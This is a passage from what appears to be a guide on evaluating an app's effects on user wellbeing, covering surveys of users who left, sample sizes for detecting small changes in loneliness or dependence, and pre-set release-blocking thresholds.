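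People who left should get the same questions and be paid to answer them. Some will have been bored, but others will have finished the story and been happy with the ending, and the app's records don't show the difference.

Measuring effects on wellbeing requires the largest groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a test needs about 1,600 people per group who answer at the end, or roughly half as many if their earlier answers predict the later ones well. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a rise in loneliness or dependence would block a release. A smaller test may still detect serious harm, but if it finds no difference, the evaluator should report the largest harm that the results can't rule out.
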